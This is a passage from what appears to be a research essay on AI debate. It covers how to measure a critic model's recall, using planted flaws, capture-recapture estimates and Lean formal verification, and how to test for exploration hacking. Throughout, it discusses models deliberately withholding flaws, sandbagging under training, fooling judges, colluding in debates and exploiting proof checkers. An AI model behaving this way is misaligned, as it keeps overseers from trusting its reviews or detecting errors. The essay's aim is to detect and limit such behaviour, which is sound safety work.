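Demonstrations help with exploration by showing the critic objections it might never try. All three methods that reward correct verdicts began with imitation, using a few thousand to about 10,000 examples. Xi and colleagues needed no stronger teacher because they had a small model write critiques and kept those that led to correct revisions. The effect on later training can be large. If demonstrations raise the chance that a critique contains a decisive objection from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of groups of 16 critiques with at least one such objection rises from 1.6% to 56%. Good examples may also recover ability that a model withholds, as they did in experiments by Jang and colleagues. But someone has to know what a good critique looks like, or be able to recognize one, and examples that repeat the same few objections would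 narrow the critic's search further.

Using different models as critics can catch flaws that one model always misses. Song's mixed pair of reviewers found more planted errors than two Claude reviews. The critics can raise these additional objections without ground truth, which is needed only to tell which ones are valid. Using different models also offers some protection against deliberate withholding, because every critic would have to withhold the same flaw to keep it hidden. That protection is weaker if the models had similar training and so have similar reasons to withhold flaws.

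An opposing critic costs more to use in training than in a single review. Kenton and colleagues had poor results with frozen critics, so a developer would probably have to train the critic as well. With several critics, the idea behind *MADA-RL* might also be useful. Rewarding each critic mainly for valid flaws that the others missed would discourage them from all raising the same complaint.

### Having a computer check every step

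In mathematics, a developer can have a computer check the whole argument instead of relying on a critic to find flaws. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

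Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checked every logical step. Lean would reject the earlier 1,000-step argument until somebody fixed its one false step, however hard that step was to notice.

Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed errors in published arguments. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and they completed their own proof by another route. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that this key theorem in the classification is true even though its published proof was wrong. A debate judge who had to rule only on the conclusion would have been right to accept it, and a critic would have earned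 no reward for finding the faulty step.

Machine checking needs no answer key, and it doesn't depend on a critic's skill, exploration or intentions. But someone has to write out the argument in full, which for the classification took nearly 2,900 lines of Lean per original page. Doubly-efficient debate also requires the proposer to spell out every step. Formalizing this enormous classification proof took 24 days, which suggests that AI agents have made writing out full arguments practical for much of mathematics.

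Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement and the formal proof, which may differ from what a person wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish producing any valid Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem from the much harder task of translating a written argument faithfully enough that Lean's verdict applies to it. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem on its own, but a developer who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning is sound would miss a flaw if an AI translator replaced the faulty step with a good one.

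A model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might also exploit the checker, either by looking for bugs in it or by proving a slightly different theorem from the one requested. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and people should run further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

A critic would still be useful for this last problem. It would only have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question, not search millions of lines of proof, and any mismatch would be a specific claim that a judge could check. Lean can check a theorem in statistics, but most of the questions for which people want debate, such as whether a researcher chose the right subgroup to report, don't have a formal statement.

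## Estimating how many flaws the critic missed

A developer who uses debate will get many answers to which the critic raised no objection. The risk that such an answer is flawed depends on the critic's recall, which the developer can't determine from the debates alone.

### Drawing conclusions from silence

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed and the critic wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones, so that it stays silent on 630 sound answers. With 80% recall, it also stays silent on 60 flawed answers. A flaw then remains in 60 of the 690 unchallenged answers, or 9%. With 50% recall, the figure is 150 of 780, or 19%. In general, if a share f of answers is flawed, and the critic objects to a share a of the flawed answers and a share b of the sound ones, then

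P(flawed, given silence) = f(1 − a) / (f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − b)).

In this example, the critic would need a recall of about 98% to bring the risk below 1%.

A developer could also hold several debates about the same answer. For papers written by an AI research agent, Buhl and colleagues suggest training a checker and using a paper only if it passes all n debates. If each debate independently has a 50% chance of exposing a flaw, ten debates that expose nothing reduce the risk in the example to about 0.1%. But repetition doesn't help with flaws the critic never sees. If those are half of all flaws, the answers that pass will include 15 flawed ones for every 70 sound ones, a risk of about 18%, however many debates the developer holds.

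Critics trained to win learn to object to almost everything, so somebody has to check their objections and count an answer as unchallenged if none of them holds up. The formula still applies if a and b include only the objections that pass the check.

Recall can be the share of flawed answers in which the critic finds a flaw, or the share of all flaws it finds. This section uses the first definition, so a critic that names one flaw in every flawed answer has perfect recall even if it misses two more in each. One flaw is enough to reject an answer, but a developer who wants to repair the answer needs to know about the others.

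### Planted flaws and known answers

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant flaws and count how many the critic finds. If it finds 40 of 50, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. In the earlier example, the chance that a flaw exists when the critic reports none could therefore be from 5% to 14%, so a precise estimate requires many planted flaws.

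According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills proposed in 1972 that developers add artificial defects to a program before testing it, to estimate how many real defects the testing misses. Suppose a tester finds 16 of 20 artificial defects and 24 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 24 are 80% of the real defects, so the program has 30 and the tester missed six. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that artificial defects are much easier to find. If the tester found only half of the real defects, the program has 48 and the tester missed 24.

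Planted flaws for AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test that plants errors in scientific manuscripts. One error changes a 2.25× speed-up to 2.5× in the text, while the results section still reports 2.25×. Another changes a statement that the training and test data don't overlap to say that they are the same, which contradicts the description of the setup. A reviewer can catch either error by comparing two passages. The agent that computes hundreds of subgroup statistics and reports only the most surprising one leaves no such contradiction in its paper, so a reviewer that catches most of the planted errors might still miss this selective reporting every time.

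Tasks with known answers avoid this problem because the proposer makes the mistakes itself. The developer collects the proposer's wrong solutions to mathematics or programming problems and counts how many the critic exposes. But a known final answer shows only that a solution is wrong, so somebody still has to check whether the critic named the real flaw.

The known answers can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that machine-generated correctness labels were often wrong, and abandoned three datasets for this reason, including the programming benchmarks APPS and BigCodeBench. Suppose ten of 100 solutions are wrong and the critic objects to eight of those and to nothing else. If the labels also mark five correct solutions as wrong, the critic's measured recall is 8 out of 15, or 53%, instead of 80%. Wrong labels matter most when the proposer is strong, because it makes few real errors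 and mislabeled solutions are then a larger share of those marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues dropped other datasets, such as ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, because their models already scored about as high as the labels' accuracy allowed.

The greatest limitation is that open-ended research has no answer key, and a critic's recall may be much lower there than on mathematics.

When no answer key exists, researchers sometimes pool the valid flaws that several reviewers found and measure each reviewer against the pool. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, the best AI system found 64.4% of the pooled critical flaws and human reviews found 31.1%. The pool leaves out any flaw that no reviewer noticed. If it held only 70% of all critical flaws, the AI system would have found about 45% of the total. The comparison between reviewers may still be fair, but each reviewer's percentage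 is too high by an unknown amount.

### Estimating unseen flaws from the overlap between critics

Biologists have a method for estimating the size of an unseen remainder. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works the same way with two critics who independently review the same answers. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

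N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one critic finds 20 flaws and a second finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws, which suggests that it finds half of all flaws, so the estimated total is 30. Together the critics found 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five that neither found. Because the numbers are small, this estimate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from zero to about 11 missed flaws.

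The formula assumes that the critics find flaws independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each critic finds 45 flaws, 32.5 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 62, so a developer would conclude that about five flaws remain after both reviews, when about 42 actually do. The critics agree on so many of the easy flaws that they appear to have found nearly everything.

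Song's experiment with 150 planted errors shows how large this effect can be with real models. Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. The formula estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. Together the models found 85 different errors, so the formula implies that they missed about 17, but they missed 65.

Spurious critiques, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals. These count as marked animals but are never caught again, so the population estimate is too high. If each critic in the first example also reported five invented flaws that the other didn't, the counts would be 25 and 20 with the same 10 shared, and the estimate would rise from 30 to 50.

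Dividing the work between critics has a similar effect. If one looks only for arithmetic errors and the other only for bad citations, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula will give a very large estimate of unseen flaws. Overestimates and underestimates won't reliably cancel out, so a plausible estimate doesn't show that the assumptions hold.

The developer also has to decide when two critics have named the same flaw. One critic might say that a proof divides by zero in line 12, and the other that the conclusion fails for empty sets. These could be the same mistake. If the developer misses two of the 10 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5.

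### How well the method worked in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand and colleagues tested it on the results of professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers grouped individual inspectors' results to form teams of different sizes and compared the estimated numbers of defects with the true numbers.

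The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method met the researchers' standard, which was a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. They recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

N = D + s × (k − 1) / k,

where k is the number of inspectors, D is the number of different defects they found, and s is the number that only one of them found. If six inspectors find 40 defects and only one of them noticed 12 of these, the estimate is 40 + 12 × 5/6 = 50. With three inspectors, the jackknife estimate was typically 27% too low. Some other versions came closer on average but were occasionally several times too high.

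The conditions were fairly favorable, because the researchers knew every defect in advance, so false alarms couldn't distort the counts, and two people merged the inspectors' lists to avoid counting any defect twice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found estimates that were too low, and attributed this to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. Correcting estimates for debate in the same way would require past cases in which the true number of flaws eventually became known.

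Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied requirements documents whose defects nobody had planted. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped to decide whether to inspect again, which is much easier than determining how many defects remain. A review of the field's first decade, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most evaluations favored the jackknife model but that there was too little experience using it in practice.

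AI critics remove one of the obstacles, since a developer can run far more than four reviews. But 50 reviews by one model are not equivalent to reviews by 50 independent inspectors. The jackknife can account for flaws that each review has a small chance of finding, but not for flaws the model never finds, because those add nothing to D or s.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses a related calculation to decide when to stop testing a program. If a developer draws n critiques that each name one flaw, and s flaws come up exactly once, then s/n estimates the chance that the next critique will name a new flaw. On average, the estimate is slightly too high, which is safer than too low. For example, if exactly three flaws come up only once in 100 critiques, the next critique has about a 3% chance of naming a new one. More critiques from this critic would therefore rarely reveal a new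 flaw, but a different critic might still find many that this one missed.

### Witnesses that fail for different reasons

An estimate of how much was missed can depend heavily on which sources it uses, as a recent study of agent logs shows. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI agents on a system whose logging components repeatedly crashed and restarted, to estimate how many actions the agents had taken, including those missing from every log.

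When two activity logs lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Comparing the logs with what the actions had left behind, such as changed database entries, succeeded in 269 of the same runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. The record of changes was also incomplete, because later actions overwrote some earlier changes, but its gaps had a different cause from those in the logs.

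Two language models reading the same text resemble the two logs. It would be better to pair a critic with something that finds flaws in a different way, such as a test suite, an attempt to repeat the experiment or a human specialist. This is only an analogy, since logs record events and critics make judgments, but Song's numbers suggest that the problem is the same.

Theodoro also ran simulations in which the estimate failed without warning. In one, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that the record of changes couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, but was barely wider than before. A developer therefore can't tell from the estimate whether two critics tend to miss the same flaws, and has to judge this from how the critics work.

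Capture-recapture is most useful for debate as a warning. Its estimates of unseen flaws tend to be too low, so if the estimate is high and somebody has checked that the objections are real, the critics are clearly missing a lot. An estimate close to zero should not reassure anyone, because the true number could still be high.

### Errors that survive training against the critic

An accurate measurement of recall can become outdated during debate training, because training changes which errors remain. The proposer loses reward for errors the critic exposes but not for those the critic misses.

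Suppose the proposer initially gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Eighty contain errors of a kind the critic exposes 90% of the time, and 20 contain errors it exposes 10% of the time. The critic's recall is (72 + 2)/100 = 74%. Training then eliminates nine tenths of the easily exposed errors and none of the others, leaving 8 that are easily exposed and 20 that are not. The critic hasn't changed, but its recall is now (7.2 + 2)/28, or about 33%.

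A test with flaws planted in the original proportions would still give a detection rate of 74%. The developer would see the critic expose about nine wrong answers, divide by 0.74, and conclude that there were 12 in all and that only three had got through. In fact, 19 had got through. That is fewer than the 26 that got through before training, but the developer would think the remaining risk was about a sixth of what it is.

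Training could also make the hidden errors more common, and a little training might be enough. In the Arcadia Alignment experiments, just selecting the answers that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy on programming problems.

Training the critic alongside the proposer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the proposer still earns reward for errors the updated critic misses.

The developer should therefore measure recall on the current proposer's errors and repeat the measurement as training continues. To do this, the developer can mix problems with known answers into the training tasks and use the answers only for measurement. The developer could also train a model to plant flaws that get past the critic. These flaws would be more realistic than a fixed set, although the model might find different weaknesses in the critic than the proposer does.

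Another option is to use a second critic that takes no part in training. Suppose it finds 20 real flaws in the trained proposer's answers, and the training critic finds only two of them. The training critic's recall on those flaws is 10%, regardless of its recall on planted flaws. This calculation doesn't assume that the critics are independent. But the developer has to keep the second critic's findings out of the reward, or the proposer will learn to get past that critic too.

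### Tests for reward the critic passed up

Another approach is to look for unused strategies instead of missed flaws. If a critic could win many more debates by arguing differently, it is probably failing to raise some objections. The exploration guarantees that Buhl and colleagues describe require ruling out such a strategy, and they list several early ideas for doing so.

The developer can freeze the proposer and continue to train the critic. If the critic's win rate rises from 40% to 55%, the original critic was winning at least 15 percentage points less often than it could have. If the win rate hardly rises, Buhl and colleagues would take this as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking either, since the critic couldn't find a weakness in its play even with further training.

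But the extra training may get stuck where the original training did, or fail to uncover objections that the critic deliberately withholds. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform, and the models kept underperforming through further reinforcement learning. Earlier experiments had mostly found that such training recovered hidden abilities. The newer models could reason and followed deliberate strategies, so this test may become less reliable as models improve. Starting from a different model, or first fine-tuning the critic on good examples, would make the training harder to resist. An increase in wins can also mislead, because the critic may only have learned to exploit the judge.

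A partial version of this test takes fewer resources and plays checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, against each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* already measured debaters' skill by their win rate against other checkpoints.

Kenton and colleagues found no consistent progress on either side late in their run, but they only matched players from the same point in the run or from points 5% of the run apart. A critic might have used a good objection early in the run and abandoned it once the proposer learned to answer it, and the proposer might later have forgotten the answer. Only matches between distant checkpoints would reveal this. The team could also have played the critics from one debate run against the proposers from another. If those critics had won much more often than the proposers' original critics,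 it would have shown that the original run had missed something.

If a developer has a weaker model that it trusts not to withhold anything, it can sample many critiques from that model, keep the best one for each answer, and measure how often that critique wins. If the best of 1,000 wins 60% of debates and the trained critic wins only 45%, the trained critic is performing worse than it should. Buhl and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on how much a model should be able to explore.

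A good result is less informative than a bad one, because the trained critic may match the weaker model and still be far below its own ability. Choosing the best of 1,000 critiques also favors critiques that fool the judge. Small effects are hard to measure, too. In the Arcadia Alignment experiments, a stronger critic seemed to help on programming problems with rebuttals when the proposer was also under strong selection, but the confidence intervals were too wide to confirm it.

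A developer could train a model on records of earlier runs to predict how much more reward a critic would earn by exploring further. If the predictions were good, the developer could check thousands of questions without running a search on each one. The model would be most useful for recognizing familiar situations, such as a critic that relies on one stock complaint and would benefit from testing small cases. However, it can learn only from discoveries made in earlier runs, so if no critic has ever found a certain kind of objection, the model will predict no gain from looking for it.

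Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new techniques for examining a model's internals will be necessary. One proposal is to use a mathematical explanation of the model's behavior to predict whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because the model explored too little. Another draws on singular learning theory, which studies how the structure of a network's weights relates to what it learns. Researchers would use it to look for additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. If a few examples of one objection would greatly raise the critic's win rate, the critic probably already has the ability to make that objection, and training has failed to bring it out.

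In principle, these methods could find an objection that the critic never produces, which sampling can't do. But they are the furthest from being usable, and a negative result would mean little until the methods had succeeded in cases where researchers knew an objection was missing. Models trained to hide an ability would be good test cases, and Jang and colleagues have since built some, though not for debate.

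All of these tests can prove that a critic falls short by finding a better strategy, but they are worse at showing that it doesn't, because a failed search may only mean the search was poor. They also all depend on the judge. If the judge rejects accurate objections that are hard to follow, a critic loses no reward by leaving them out, and even a perfect exploration guarantee would not reveal the omission.

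### Whether a full guarantee is possible

When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published the safety case by Buhl and colleagues online, one commenter argued that getting a guarantee for every case would be nearly as hard as solving alignment. If a model knows a password that the judge could check, a critic that revealed it might win the debate, but random sampling would practically never produce it. To rule out missed reward of this kind, the developer would need a way to make the model reveal anything it knows that somebody could verify.

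This argument is convincing against a guarantee that covers every possible secret. It matters less for a developer who can tolerate some errors and only needs evidence that a particular critic isn't missing a large share of the flaws. The same commenter thought it was very doable to handle some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of capability. Responding to a related worry that debaters would collude to deceive the judge, one author said that evidence of little gain from further exploration would count against such collusion.

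The commenter's other objection, which may be harder to avoid in practice, is that more training will probably always make debaters somewhat better. A developer who waits for the gains to stop may wait forever, and so needs another way to decide when the critic is good enough. The developer could check a sample of the debates that the original critic lost and a further-trained critic wins. If the new wins come from bluffing, the extra training has made the critic worse for the developer's purposes. If they come from real flaws, their number is a minimum for how many the original critic missed.
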